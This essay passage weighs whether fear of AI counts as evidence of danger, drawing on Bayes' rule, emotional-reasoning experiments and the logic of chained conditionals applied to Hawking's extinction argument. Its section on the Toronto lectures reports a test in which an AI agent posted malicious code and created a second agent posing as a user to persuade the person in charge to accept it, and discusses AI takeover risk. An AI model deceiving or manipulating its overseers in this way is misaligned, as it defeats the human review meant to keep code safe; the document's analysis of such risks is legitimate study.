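Inferring safety from a lack of anxiety is invalid, because even if anxiety were always a sign of danger, there could be dangers that make nobody anxious. Carbon monoxide, for example, has no smell, and people can breathe a fatal amount without becoming alarmed.

A calm person might instead start from the premise "if there is danger, I feel anxious" and conclude from their lack of anxiety that there is no danger. This inference is valid and is called modus tollens (if A then B; not B; therefore not A). But the premise is false unless the person notices every danger. A passenger can feel calm in a lift without knowing that its cable is frayed.

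People can also be optimistic about AI because they find a happy outcome attractive. In May 2014, months before the BBC interview, a blogger called Singularity Utopia coined the term "the Hawking Fallacy" for what they considered an irrational fear of AI. Cameron reports in *The Hawking Fallacy Argued, A Personal Opinion* (2014) that the blogger expected a superintelligence to be rational and therefore almost certainly benevolent. Cameron found this prospect appealing, but replied that hoping for it would not make it happen.

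The blogger did offer a reason, which was that a rational being would have no interest in destroying or enslaving humanity. Pinker's distinction between intelligence and goals counts against it, because if intelligence does not make a machine want to dominate people, it does not make a machine want to help them either.

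## The view that fear is evidence, though often weak

A third view is that fear of AI is evidence of danger, though usually weak evidence. Hawking's critics treat the fear as an error, and his defenders reply that their case doesn't depend on fear. Inferring danger from fear is invalid as a deduction because it affirms the consequent, but an effect can still make its cause more probable. A wet pavement, for example, makes it more likely that it has rained.

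### How much fear should change a belief

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the size of the change. Let D stand for danger and F for fear:

> P(D | F) = P(F | D) × P(D) / [P(F | D) × P(D) + P(F | not-D) × P(not-D)]

P(D) is the prior, the probability of danger before we take the fear into account. P(F | D) is the probability that a person would feel fear if there were danger, and P(F | not-D) is the probability that they would feel it if there were none. The rule combines these into P(D | F), the probability of danger given the fear.

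Suppose that 10% of the lifts in a neglected building are dangerous, and that a nervous passenger feels fear in 90% of the dangerous ones and 60% of the safe ones. In 1,000 rides, the passenger will be frightened 90 times in dangerous lifts and 540 times in safe ones. Fear therefore raises the probability of danger from 10% to 90 in 630, or about 14%. A steadier passenger also feels fear in 90% of dangerous lifts, but in only 10% of safe ones. This passenger will be frightened 90 times in each kind of lift, so fear raises the probability of danger to 50%.

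The steadier passenger's fear is better evidence because it distinguishes better between dangerous and safe lifts. Statisticians measure this with the likelihood ratio, P(F | D) divided by P(F | not-D), which is 1.5 for the nervous passenger and 9 for the steadier one. Someone who is just as likely to be afraid in a safe lift as in a dangerous one has a ratio of 1 and learns nothing about the danger from being afraid.

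Calm is evidence too. If the nervous passenger feels no fear, the probability of danger falls from 10% to about 3%. But calm is no evidence that the air is free of carbon monoxide, because people feel equally calm whether or not the gas is present.

### Feelings as information

The psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore proposed in 1983 that people routinely use their feelings as evidence, a theory now known as affect-as-information. When people are asked to judge something, they check how they feel about it, and they may mistake an existing mood for a reaction to it.

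In *Mood as Information* (2003), Schwarz and Clore review the two experiments behind the theory. In the first, students sat in a small soundproofed room and described a happy or sad event in detail, then rated their satisfaction with life as a whole. Recalling a sad event lowered the ratings, but it had little effect on students who had heard beforehand that the room made people tense and depressed, because they could blame the room for their mood. In the second, an interviewer telephoned students on sunny or rainy days. According to Feddersen, Metcalfe and Wooden (2015), average life satisfaction was 6.57 out of 10 on sunny days and 4.86 on rainy ones. The difference disappeared when the interviewer first asked about the weather.

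Discounting a feeling in this way makes sense under Bayes' rule. If rain would lower someone's mood however well their life was going, a low mood on a rainy day has a likelihood ratio of about 1 as evidence about their life. People seem to recognise this once they notice the rain, but until then they assume the feeling is relevant. A lift passenger who remembers drinking four cups of coffee should likewise give less weight to a racing heart.

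The weather result has not held up well. In *Rain & Happiness*, Simonsohn (2015) points out that Feddersen and colleagues found almost no effect of weather in about 90,000 Australian survey responses, and that a study of a million Americans found none. The original difference was also implausibly large, slightly more than the usual gap in life satisfaction between newly married and newly widowed people. Simonsohn adds that this doesn't refute the theory, because weather hardly changes people's moods and is therefore a poor way to test what moods do.

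Other experiments suggest that feelings affect judgements about unrelated things. *Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) describes one in which people who had read sad newspaper stories gave higher estimates of the risk of dying from floods or disease. Fear of AI is less open to this mistake than a vague mood. Schwarz and Clore note that emotions, unlike moods, are usually about something in particular, so people are less likely to attach them to the wrong thing.

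Even a feeling about the right thing can be misleading. In *The affect heuristic*, Slovic, Finucane and colleagues (2007) argue that people use the good and bad feelings attached to their mental images as a shortcut, instead of weighing pros and cons. They asked people to rate a gamble with 7 chances in 36 of winning $9, and it scored 9.4 out of 20. When they added a loss of 5 cents for the other 29 outcomes, the score rose to 14.9. The second gamble is worse, but $9 feels like more when people can compare it with a 5-cent loss.

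### What fear responds to

Fear can carry information. In a card game devised by the neurologist Antonio Damasio and his colleagues, players chose from four decks. Two decks paid more per card but occasionally produced losses large enough to wipe out the gains. Healthy players began to sweat slightly before drawing from these decks and learned to avoid them. Patients with damage to the front of the brain did not sweat beforehand and often went bankrupt, although they understood the game and wanted to win. Loewenstein and colleagues add that the fearless patients would have done better if the frightening decks had been the profitable ones. Fear helped the healthy players because the decks that scared them in this game were also the unprofitable ones.

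Loewenstein and colleagues propose, in their risk-as-feelings hypothesis, that people's emotional reactions to a risk often differ from their considered estimates of it, and that behaviour then tends to follow the emotion. Some of the evidence they cite comes from experiments in which people waited for an electric shock. Their hearts beat faster when they expected a stronger shock, but the probability of the shock made no difference unless it was zero. In another experiment, people would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a shock and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. When the threat was losing $20, the amounts were $1 and $18.

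This suggests that fear is better evidence of how bad an outcome would be than of how likely it is. Human extinction is about as bad as anyone can imagine, so a person who thinks it has a 1% chance could be almost as frightened as one who thinks it has a 50% chance.

Fear also grows when people imagine an event vividly or when the event gets closer. In one study, nine students agreed to tell a joke to their class a week later for $1, but six backed out when the time came. Fear can be too weak as well as too strong. People are quick to fear snakes and heights but have little fear of cars or cigarettes, which are recent inventions. AI is more recent still, so the public might fear it too little.

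### Whether fear fits its object

Philosophers of emotion ask whether a feeling is fitting. Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson hold in *The Moralistic Fallacy* (2000) that fear is fitting if its object really is fearsome, as amusement is fitting if a joke really is funny. A joke can be funny even when it would be cruel to laugh, so an emotion can fit its object without being right or useful to feel. An emotion can also be right or useful to feel without fitting its object. Quillette's *Plenty of Room for AI-nxiety* argues that AI researchers ought to be anxious because anxiety will make them double-check their work. This might be a good reason to encourage the feeling, but it is not evidence that AI is dangerous.

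Someone who calls a passenger's fear of a lift fitting is already saying that the lift is dangerous, so the concept of fitting fear cannot help anyone find out whether a particular fear fits.

Sabine Roeser, a philosopher of technology, gives emotions a larger role. In *Risk, Technology, and Moral Emotions* (2018), she argues that they help people notice moral features of a risk that a count of expected deaths leaves out, such as whether the people exposed agreed to it and whether they share in the benefits. A person who dreads advanced AI may be responding to the fact that a few companies are taking a risk on everyone's behalf, which would be a reasonable complaint even if the risk were small. Feelings can be wrong about values too, as fear of foreigners often is, so they need checking. Roeser's argument is strongest on what people stand to lose, where the shock experiments also favour fear,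 but it gives no special reason to trust fear about how likely the loss is.

### How well fear of AI discriminates

The card players' fear became informative because they kept drawing cards and losing money. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, so nobody's fear of one has been trained this way.

Fear of AI depends partly on the person feeling it. Castelo and Ward (2021), in *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 400 people online. Women rated the risk of relying on AI in general about 7 points higher than men did on a 100-point scale, and socially conservative people saw more risk in driverless cars and medical AI. The technology was the same for all of them, so these differences reflect the respondents more than AI. But the differences explained only a small part of the variation in the ratings, and most of the questions concerned AI built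 for a single task. Imagination may also matter. In *Feelings-As-Embodied Information*, Tiba (2018) suggests that anxious people judge danger partly from unusually vivid imagined feelings, but this proposal still needs testing.

Fear also spreads from person to person, which makes it easy to count the same evidence twice. If one person's fear has a likelihood ratio of 9, it raises a 10% probability of danger to 50%. A second person's fear with the same ratio raises it to 90% if the two became afraid independently. If the second person is afraid only because the first one is, the probability should stay at 50%. The journalist Paul Wells wrote in *Driverless* (2026) that two experts speaking in Toronto had made the risks of AI "feel more real and urgent". His alarm came from theirs, so it is not additional evidence of danger.

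### The warnings in Toronto

The two experts were Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, and Paul Christiano, who invented a widely used method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers. At the Hinton Lectures in November 2026, Christiano warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field 2026, *'Sock puppets'*, Forbes Australia). By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and that people could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. He put the risk for the next year at about 10% (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). Hinton said that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed and that nobody knew how to control it.

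An expert's alarm may be better evidence of danger than other people's. If a lift engineer turns pale at a creak, the other passengers have more reason to worry than if an ordinary passenger did, because the engineer has heard thousands of harmless creaks. Hinton and Christiano know a great deal about existing AI, but neither has experience of superintelligence.

We also have to ask how likely the warnings would have been if there were little danger. The AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026* (2026) describes the series as a platform for leading AI safety researchers, many of whom chose the field because they were worried. Some warning was therefore likely either way, and the details are more informative. Hinton admitted that for most of his career he had assumed it would be good for neural networks to surpass human intelligence, so a gloomy temperament does not explain his warning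 well. Christiano had just joined OpenAI's board when he argued that AI companies should pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their secrets from theft (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026). That is an odd thing to argue if he was trying to promote the company.

Both men gave reasons. Christiano argued that training rewards AI for scoring well, which is different from wanting to help, and that systems are learning to cheat. He described a test in which an AI agent posted malicious code on a public site, then created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user to persuade the person in charge to accept the code. Hinton compared humans supervising a superintelligence to a five-year-old supervising a tough adult.

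Once a listener knows these reasons and can judge them, the expert's alarm adds much less. If the engineer turned pale because of a frayed cable that the passengers can also see, they shouldn't treat the engineer's face as separate evidence. The expert's confidence is still some evidence if it rests on knowledge that is hard to explain, or on greater skill than the listener has at weighing evidence. It is hard to say how much, and anyone who counts Christiano's alarm must also count the calm of experts such as Rollo Carpenter, who expected humans to stay in charge for a long time.

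### Whether this readmits the fallacy

Treating fear as evidence differs from ex-consequentia reasoning, though a critic might object that it is the same reasoning under a more respectable name. The anxious passenger concludes that there must be danger, whereas the nervous passenger who uses Bayes' rule puts the chance of danger at 14%. The rule also requires a false-alarm rate, which has to come from a record of past rides, not from the feeling.

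Bayes' rule also shows what is wrong with the vicious circle of fear that clinicians describe. Suppose the nervous passenger raises the estimate from 10% to 14%, becomes more anxious as a result, and treats the extra anxiety as fresh evidence with the same ratio of 1.5. The estimate rises to 20%, then 27%, and after six rounds it passes 50%, although nothing about the lift has changed. The passenger is wrong to count the later anxiety as evidence, because it came from the passenger's own estimate and would have arisen in a safe lift too, so its ratio is 1.

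The same point applies to Hoorn and Tuinhof's version of Hawking's warning. If the four-step chain caused his anxiety, it adds no evidence for anyone who already knows the chain. If the anxiety came first, from horror films for example, Hawking would probably have felt it whether or not AI was dangerous.

The critic is right that nobody knows the prior or the false-alarm rate for superintelligence. People who are already afraid could choose figures that justify their fear, and the calculation would make their guesses look like measurements.

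## Does anxiety make people believe in danger?

Hoorn and Tuinhof's account of Hawking's warning depends on the psychological claim that fear can produce a belief in danger. Psychologists have tested this claim since 1995. Most of their experiments concern lifts, spiders and dirty hands, so they bear on AI only indirectly.

### Four endings to a lift ride

Arntz, Rauner and Van den Hout asked people to read short stories and imagine themselves in each one. In the best known, you are riding from the fifth floor to the first in the largest department store in Maastricht. The lift is full and breathing is getting harder. The story then ends in one of four ways, which Gangemi and colleagues reproduce in their 2021 review:

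| | You are not anxious | You are anxious |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | A passenger you have liked for some time falls into your arms by accident, and you smile. | You suddenly become very anxious. |
| **Dangerous** | The lift sticks between floors, the ventilator stops and two people faint. One is the passenger you like, who falls into your arms, and you smile. | The lift sticks between floors, two people faint, and you suddenly become very anxious. |

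There were four such stories, each with four endings. After each ending, participants marked on a 100-millimetre line how dangerous the situation was. Later researchers turned the ratings into a single score for emotional reasoning, the average amount that described anxiety adds to the danger:

> score = ½ [(safe, anxious − safe, calm) + (dangerous, anxious − dangerous, calm)]

Suppose someone rates the safe lift at 25 when calm and 45 when anxious, and the stuck lift at 70 when calm and 80 when anxious. Anxiety has added 20 points in the first case and 10 in the second, so the score is the average, 15. A person who judged only by the state of the lift would score 0.

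The patients were 52 people with spider phobia, 41 with panic disorder, 38 with social phobia and 31 with other anxiety disorders. The control group was 24 people without a disorder. *Is there evidence that emotional reasoning processing underlies emotional disorders in adults?* (Paredes-Mealla, Martínez-Borba and colleagues, 2022) lists only nine people with spider phobia, but this must be a mistake. The statistics it quotes from the experiment imply about 179 participants. The total would be 143 with nine spider phobics and 186 with 52, and the gap between 186 and 179 could be explained if a few people left ratings out.

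All four groups of patients rated the situations as more dangerous when the story described them as anxious. The controls' ratings hardly changed (a t value of 0.49, when about 2 is the usual threshold for statistical significance). The patients inferred danger from anxiety in every kind of story. For example, people with panic disorder also did so when the story was about a spider. The patients were also worse than the controls at telling the safe endings from the dangerous ones, as Hoorn and Tuinhof's theory of false alarms would predict.

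The endings don't match perfectly. The calm ones add a romantic opportunity, and the safe, anxious one contains no reassurance, so a reader might think something in the lift caused the anxiety. But the controls read the same words, so the wording alone cannot explain why the patients reacted more strongly. The small control group is a more serious weakness, because an experiment can easily miss a modest effect in 24 people.

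Under Bayes' rule, the patients should have given their anxiety less weight than the controls did, because the patients are often anxious in safe places. The controls may have made the opposite mistake in the safe story by ignoring a feeling that was probably a better guide for them than for the patients.

### Intrusive memories and avoidance

*Emotion- and intrusion-based reasoning in Vietnam veterans* (Engelhard et al., 2001) found similar reasoning in veterans with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). The researchers read three of the original stories by telephone to 15 veterans with PTSD and 15 without, and added new stories about intrusions, which are unwanted memories of a trauma. The veterans without PTSD judged danger by the facts in the story. Those with PTSD also inferred it from anxiety and from intrusions, largely because these made the situation seem out of control. The tendency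 to infer danger from anxiety was unrelated to intelligence. This weakens any argument that Hawking was too intelligent to make this mistake, although 30 veterans are too few to settle the point.

People can also infer danger from what they do. The psychiatrist Francesco Mancini treated a man with panic disorder who argued that he must have been losing control because he had run out of the room so fast. *Behavior as information* (Gangemi, Mancini and van den Hout, 2012) tested this kind of inference with 31 people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, 22 with panic disorder, 17 with social phobia and 31 controls. In one story, you are cooking with an infected cut on your hand when you remember a documentary explaining that this is harmless. You then either carry on cooking or start washing your hands repeatedly.

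Washing the cut cannot make it more dangerous, but the patients rated the danger higher when a story included a precaution like this. On a ten-centimetre line, their ratings rose by an average of about 1.1 centimetres in each patient group across all the stories. The controls' ratings rose by 0.3 centimetres, which could be chance. The effect was strongest in the safe stories. When a story contained a real danger, most people rated it fairly high whether or not they imagined taking a precaution.

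Gangemi and colleagues recruited their controls through a university psychology department, so some of them may have guessed the purpose of the experiment. *Behavior as information about threat in anxiety disorders* (2014) describes a retest with 90 patients and a matched group who knew nothing about the psychology involved. It measures the evidence with Bayes factors, which are likelihood ratios for comparing hypotheses. The original data gave a factor of 3.31 in favour of the hypothesis that patients infer more danger from precautions than other people do, especially in safe situations. The new data gave 2.34. Their product, 7.75, is enough to raise the probability of a hypothesis from 50% to about 89%. The retest supports the original finding but would be weak evidence on its own.

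### People without an anxiety disorder

Nobody has suggested that most people who fear AI have an anxiety disorder, so it matters whether healthy people also infer danger from anxiety. The healthy controls in Arntz, Rauner and Van den Hout's study did not, but later results are mixed.

Miriam Lommen and three colleagues compared patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder, patients with other anxiety disorders, and healthy people. According to Gangemi and colleagues, who cite the results from a conference paper, the healthy group also inferred danger from anxiety, but only when the situation was objectively safe. That limit makes sense, because someone in a lift stuck between floors can tell that something is wrong without relying on anxiety. But it means that healthy people make the inference when it is most likely to mislead them.

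Berle and Moulds (2013), in *Emotional Reasoning Processes and Dysphoric Mood*, gave 70 Australian students six stories about topics such as exams and friendships, along with the original story about panic. Students in low spirits and students in good spirits both judged situations as worse when the story included an unhappy feeling, and the two groups did not differ significantly. In a second study of 118 students, those with many anxiety symptoms did not infer more danger from anxiety in the panic story than those with few. This counts against the original finding, although students with anxiety symptoms are usually less anxious than patients, and a single story is a weak test.

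The second study also included the Wason selection task, a puzzle in which people choose which cards to turn over to check an "if … then" rule. Emotional reasoning was unrelated to performance on it. Hoorn and Tuinhof treat the inference from anxiety to danger as a logical mistake that a tableau can expose. But if people who do well on the task are just as likely as others to make that inference, teaching them that affirming the consequent is invalid may not stop them.

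Ordinary children make the inference as well. *Emotional reasoning and parent-based reasoning in non-clinical children* (2008) reports a study of 122 children aged 8 to 14, who gave higher danger ratings when a story described them as anxious, and also when it described a parent as anxious. The effect of a parent's anxiety may be closer to the fear of AI, since most people who have heard warnings about superintelligence learned of the danger from someone else's alarm. A child has good reason to trust a parent who is better at recognising danger, but these children relied on a parent's anxiety even when the story also described the situation as safe.

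### Described anxiety and felt anxiety

In all these experiments, the anxiety is part of the story participants read. Someone who reads "Suddenly you become very anxious" may feel calm, so the ratings show what people infer from the idea of being anxious. Hoorn and Tuinhof's claim is about real fear, so researchers have to change how people feel to test it.

In a 1998 study that Gangemi and colleagues summarise, Gasper and Clore found that people put into a negative mood, such as sadness, judged bad events to be more likely and more severe than people in a positive mood did. This fits the theory that people use feelings as information. But the negative mood raised the estimates only among people who were anxious by temperament.

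A 2007 experiment by Gangemi, Mancini and van den Hout is harder to reconcile with the claim. They asked 120 people to write about an event that had made them feel guilty, one that had made them anxious, or a neutral one. Participants then imagined going out to a pub with friends and realising that they might have left the shutters of the house open, and estimated how likely a burglary was and how bad it would be. Guilt raised the estimates, but anxiety did not. In a later review, Gangemi and colleagues add that guilt had this effect only on people prone to guilt, but Paredes-Mealla and colleagues report that this difference between people fell short of statistical significance.

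Guilt may have mattered because the story was about carelessness. If so, a feeling affects a judgement mainly when it seems relevant to that judgement, and anxiety might have had more effect on a story about an intruder. Or perhaps writing about an old worry does not make people very anxious. Either way, the experiment shows that a frightened person does not automatically see more danger in everything.

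A danger rating may not express a belief. Many people with phobias admit that the spider in front of them is harmless but are terrified anyway. When they rate a spider as dangerous, they may be reporting how the situation feels rather than how likely they think a bite is.

### Anxiety, depression and the quality of the evidence

Paredes-Mealla and colleagues searched four databases for studies of emotional reasoning in adults with emotional disorders and found nine papers that met their criteria. They concluded that emotional reasoning is associated with anxiety and that people with more severe anxiety do it more. They could not establish a link with depression. In one of the nine papers, 27 people who were currently depressed did not reason from their feelings significantly more than 51 who were not.

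The evidence comes from only nine papers, published between 1995 and 2016. Five are from the Netherlands, three from Australia and one from Italy, and several share authors. Five of the nine relied on people without a diagnosis, often students. The methods differed too much for the reviewers to combine the results into one estimate. Nobody had systematically checked whether the stories measure how people reason in real life, and Gangemi and colleagues admit that imagining a situation may not match being in it. They suggest that the effect could be stronger in real life, which is plausible but untested. It might also be weaker, because a passenger in a real lift can look around, ask someone or press the alarm button, and any of these might correct the inference.

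### Whether the inference keeps fear going

Anxious people may infer danger from their anxiety. The clinicians' vicious circle is the stronger claim that this inference also keeps them anxious. If that is right, people who reason this way should have worse symptoms later, and changing how they reason should make them less afraid.

In *A longitudinal study of “intrusion-based reasoning” and posttraumatic stress disorder*, Engelhard, van den Hout and colleagues (2002) tested residents of a Belgian town within a month of a train crash there. Of these, 29 had seen the crash and 14 had not. The witnesses rated stories as more dangerous when these included intrusive memories of the crash. Witnesses who showed this effect more strongly had more PTSD symptoms, both then and three and a half months after the crash. After the researchers controlled for initial symptoms, the correlation with later symptoms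 was 0.26, and a correlation at least that strong would occur by chance about 9% of the time. The reasoning may prolong the disorder, or both may be worse in people whom the crash affected more.

Other follow-ups are no clearer. Emotional reasoning did not predict depressive symptoms eight weeks later among Berle and Moulds's students. In *Emotional reasoning and parent-based reasoning in non-clinical children*, anxious children reasoned more from their feelings ten months later, which suggests that anxiety may produce the reasoning. In the other direction, emotional reasoning predicted more later anxiety in younger children but less in older ones.

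Berle and colleagues studied patients at an Australian anxiety clinic before and after up to 12 sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy. At the start, 36 patients rated situations about 17 points more dangerous on a 100-point scale when the story described anxiety. Among the 25 who provided complete data, anxiety and depression fell substantially, but only one of six measures of emotional reasoning changed significantly: the tendency to feel incompetent because one is anxious. The patients got better while still inferring danger from anxiety about as much as before, which is hard to explain if that inference was keeping them ill.

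A defender of the vicious circle could answer this result in several ways. The study was too small to detect anything but a large change, it had no control group, and the patients remembered many of the stories from the first test. Their therapists may never have discussed emotional reasoning with them. And if therapy made the patients anxious less often, they would have had fewer occasions to make the inference, even if they were still inclined to.

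Lommen and colleagues tried to change the reasoning directly. They chose students who feared spiders and who relied on their feelings more than average, and gave them 60 scenarios on a computer. Each scenario described a safe or dangerous situation and an anxious or calm reaction, and the student completed the final sentence with a good or bad outcome. For 29 students, the computer marked answers correct if they matched the facts. For another 29, it marked answers correct if they matched the feeling, so the correct outcome after an anxious reaction was always bad.

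Paredes-Mealla and colleagues report that emotional reasoning fell by about 13 points in students who had learned to rely on the facts and did not change in the comparison group. The first group also came to see a spider as less dangerous, and the difference remained the next day among the 31 students who returned. But the first group went no closer to the spider than the comparison group did.

This is the best evidence that inferring danger from anxiety affects what people believe about a feared object. Part of the difference may have arisen because the comparison group had been practising the fallacy. The unchanged behaviour suggests that someone can stop treating fear as a sign of danger and still be afraid.

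### Anxiety about AI

Most research on AI anxiety is about how AI affects people's wellbeing or whether they will accept a product. It seldom distinguishes being afraid of AI from believing that AI is dangerous.

Jo's review cites a survey of 217 Romanian adults in which those who reported more stress from AI also reported more anxiety and depression. The stress accounted for about 12% of the variation in anxiety and 10% in depression. Because the survey was taken at a single point in time, it cannot show whether AI makes people anxious or anxious people find AI more stressful. The researchers used a general measure of stress from technology, and neither correlation concerns how dangerous people think AI is.

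A further difficulty is that a common questionnaire, the Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Scale, measures beliefs about what AI will do as well as feelings. It covers learning to use AI, losing one's job to it, humanlike AI, and "sociotechnical blindness", Johnson and Verdicchio's term for forgetting the people behind AI. According to Jo, this last part includes concern that humans will depend on AI or that it will exclude them. If researchers find that people with high scores think AI is risky, part of the correlation comes from asking about the same belief twice.

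Jo also describes four ways people may come to fear AI: a bad experience of their own, seeing or hearing of harm to others, learning about the risks from the media, and a basic unease about the unknown. Only the last clearly resembles Hoorn and Tuinhof's account, in which the fear comes before any reason for it.

An experiment can separate causes that a survey cannot. In *Attitudes towards AI counseling*, Keung and So (2025) had 110 people in Hong Kong chat with the same counselling program, built on OpenAI's GPT-4. They told some participants they were talking to a human and others they were talking to an AI. Those who believed it was an AI rated its support about half a standard deviation lower, although the conversations reduced stress. Keung and So call this bias "perceptual fear".

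The name is misleading because the researchers changed the label. People might give an AI counsellor a lower rating because they find it cold or think sympathy from a machine is worthless, without being afraid of it. The ratings also concerned the quality of support, not danger. The experiment is good evidence that beliefs about AI can affect how people judge the same words, but it does not test whether fear makes people believe that AI is dangerous.

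### How to test whether fear causes the belief

There is a large gap between the lift experiments and the AI studies. In a lift story, the danger is personal and immediate, and a mechanic could check whether it is real. Hawking was forecasting a danger to everyone from a technology that did not yet exist. People may rely on their feelings more in such a case because they have little else to go on, or less because a forecast for the whole world does not feel like a personal threat. The veterans' experience suggests one way fear could matter. If anxiety makes a situation seem uncontrollable, it might also make an AI seem uncontrollable, and whether AI can be controlled is one of the points in dispute.

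To test this directly, experimenters would have to make people afraid of something unrelated to AI. They could, for example, tell a random half of the participants to expect a mild electric shock at the end of the session, while the other half waited without that threat. All participants would then read about advanced AI and estimate the probability of each of Hawking's four steps. They would also estimate some unrelated risks, such as an asteroid impact, to show whether fear made them more pessimistic in general or only about AI.

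Participants should also read different texts. Some would get a strong argument that AI is dangerous, some a weak one with an obvious gap, and some a neutral description. Fear might raise everyone's estimates by the same amount, or it might make people worse at noticing the gap, so that the weak argument persuades frightened readers almost as well as the strong one. The second result would damage the warnings more, because it would mean frightened people's reasons are less reliable than they appear.

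Just before some of the frightened participants give their estimates, the experimenters should also remind them that waiting for a shock makes people tense. If the reminder brings their estimates back down, these participants had been treating their fear as information about AI. If it makes no difference, fear may affect the estimates in another way, perhaps by bringing frightening examples to mind.

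Such an experiment would need many more people than the clinical ones. By a common rule of thumb, each group needs about 16/*d*² participants, where *d* is the size of the effect in standard deviations. Detecting an effect of 0.2, which is small but could matter across a whole population, would take about 400 people per group, compared with the 24 controls in Arntz, Rauner and Van den Hout's study.

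If fear had no effect in a group of that size, Hoorn and Tuinhof's account would lose much of its psychological support. If it had a clear effect, critics could reasonably discount frightened people's estimates but would still not know whose estimates were more accurate. To find out, researchers could add questions about AI whose answers will be known within a few months, such as whether the next version of a model will try to evade its safety tests, and compare how well the frightened and calm participants predict the answers.

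## How much certainty survives a chain of ifs

Most of Hoorn and Tuinhof's doubts about Hawking's warning amount to saying that the next step might not follow. One such doubt is enough to rebut the claim that AI will certainly end the human race, because the chain makes its conclusion certain only if all four of its claims are certain. But Hawking said only that AI "could" do this. The risk from AI may be large even if a step might not follow, just as a bridge that might not collapse may still have a one in three chance of collapsing.

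A critic who can show that one step is very improbable has a much stronger objection. The chain ends in extinction only if all four steps happen, so it cannot be more probable than its least probable step. If superseded humans would have at most a 1% chance of dying out, the risk from this chain is at most 1%, however likely the other steps are.

### When chaining fails

Hoorn and Tuinhof join Hawking's conditionals into one, "if AI becomes autonomous, the human race will end", and accept this step as good logic. Inferring "if A then C" from "if A then B" and "if B then C" is valid for the material conditional, the "if" of elementary logic, which is false only when its antecedent is true and its consequent is false. Suppose "if A then C" is false, so A is true and C is false. If B is true, "if B then C" is false. If B is false, "if A then B" is false. Either way, one of the premises is false,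 so true premises cannot lead to a false conclusion.

A material conditional is true whenever its antecedent is false, but people rarely use "if" this way. Under this reading, someone who thinks AI will probably never become autonomous would have to agree that "if AI becomes autonomous, it will end the human race" and "if AI becomes autonomous, it will bring world peace" are both probably true.

Everyday conditionals don't always chain. The philosopher Ernest Adams (1965), in *The Logic of Conditionals*, gave a counterexample about an election, which runs roughly as follows:

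> If Smith dies before polling day, Brown will win.
> If Brown wins, Smith will retire from politics.
> Therefore, if Smith dies before polling day, Smith will retire from politics.

Adams measured the probability of a conditional by the probability of its consequent given its antecedent. In an election that could go 1,000 equally likely ways, Smith dies in 10, and Brown wins all 10. Smith survives the other 990, and in 490 of those Brown wins and Smith retires. "If Smith dies, Brown wins" therefore has a probability of 100%, and "if Brown wins, Smith retires" has a probability of 98%, since Smith retires in 490 of Brown's 500 victories. Chaining the two gives "if Smith dies, he retires," which has a probability of zero.

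The philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis also rejected chaining. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals* explains that, on their theories, we evaluate "if A, then B" by taking the situations in which A is true that are most like the real one, and checking whether B is true in them. When we ask what happens if Brown wins, we consider situations in which Smith is alive, so they don't show what happens if Smith is dead. Haze proves in *Sufficient Conditions for Counterfactual Transitivity and Antecedent Strengthening* that chaining "would" conditionals is safe if every situation relevant to the conclusion is also relevant to each premise.

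The same mistake is possible with Hawking's chain. Someone might doubt that "if AI redesigns itself, it will supersede humans" because they imagine engineers supervising the AI as it improves its own code. But if the first step of the chain has already put AI beyond human control, those engineers are no longer in charge.

We can repair the chain by judging each link on the assumption that all the earlier steps have happened. We can infer "if A, then C" from "if A, then B" and "if A and B, then C". In the election example, the second premise becomes "if Smith dies and Brown wins, Smith will retire", which is plainly false.

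In *Considering the Exceptions*, Simonelli argues that even the repaired pattern can fail. Suppose that if Bella is a bird, she flies, and that if she is a bird and flies, she is not a penguin. It still seems wrong to conclude that if Bella is a bird, she is not a penguin, since she might be one. The example shows why we should keep the word "probably". If 95% of the birds in a zoo fly, and penguins don't, then at least 95% of the birds are not penguins, so a bird chosen at random is probably not one.

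### Multiplying the links

Once each link assumes the earlier steps, we can multiply the probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* traces this product rule to Thomas Bayes in 1763. For Hawking's four steps it gives:

> P(A and B and C and D) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B) × P(D | A and B and C)

Suppose, for illustration, that AI has an 80% chance of becoming autonomous. If it does, it has a 70% chance of redesigning itself. If it does that, it has a 60% chance of superseding humans, who then have a 50% chance of dying out. The chance that all four happen is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.168, or 16.8%.

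Each of these steps is at least 50% likely, but the chance that all of them hold is only about one in six. Someone who finds each step plausible can therefore easily overestimate the risk. A critic can also underestimate it, because a one in six chance of human extinction would be enormous.

Adams proved that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion is never greater than the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. If we are 95% sure of each of Hawking's four claims, we can be at least 80% sure of the conclusion. In the illustration, the uncertainties add up to 140%, so the rule doesn't guarantee any certainty in the conclusion.

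Other routes may lead to the same outcome. AI might supersede humans without redesigning itself, for example because human engineers kept improving it. In the illustration, there is a 24% chance that AI becomes autonomous but does not redesign itself (0.8 × 0.3). Suppose that it would then have a 30% chance of superseding humans, and that humans, if superseded, would again have a 50% chance of dying out. This route adds 3.6 percentage points (0.24 × 0.3 × 0.5) and brings the total to 20.4%.

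The product for a single chain is therefore a lower bound on the risk when other routes exist, and breaking one link may not eliminate the risk. If someone proved that AI would never redesign itself, the original chain would contribute nothing, but every autonomous AI would take the other route. The risk would fall from 20.4% to 12% (0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5).

### Winfield's ifs and Carlsmith's premises

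In August 2014, four months before Hawking's BBC interview, the roboticist Alan Winfield (2014) used a string of ifs to argue in *Artificial intelligence will not turn into a Frankenstein’s monster* that the danger was improbable, though not impossible. People would have to build an AI equal to humans. It would have to understand fully how it worked, and then use that knowledge to become superintelligent. It would have to start consuming resources, by accident or out of malice. Finally, people would have to fail to pull the plug.

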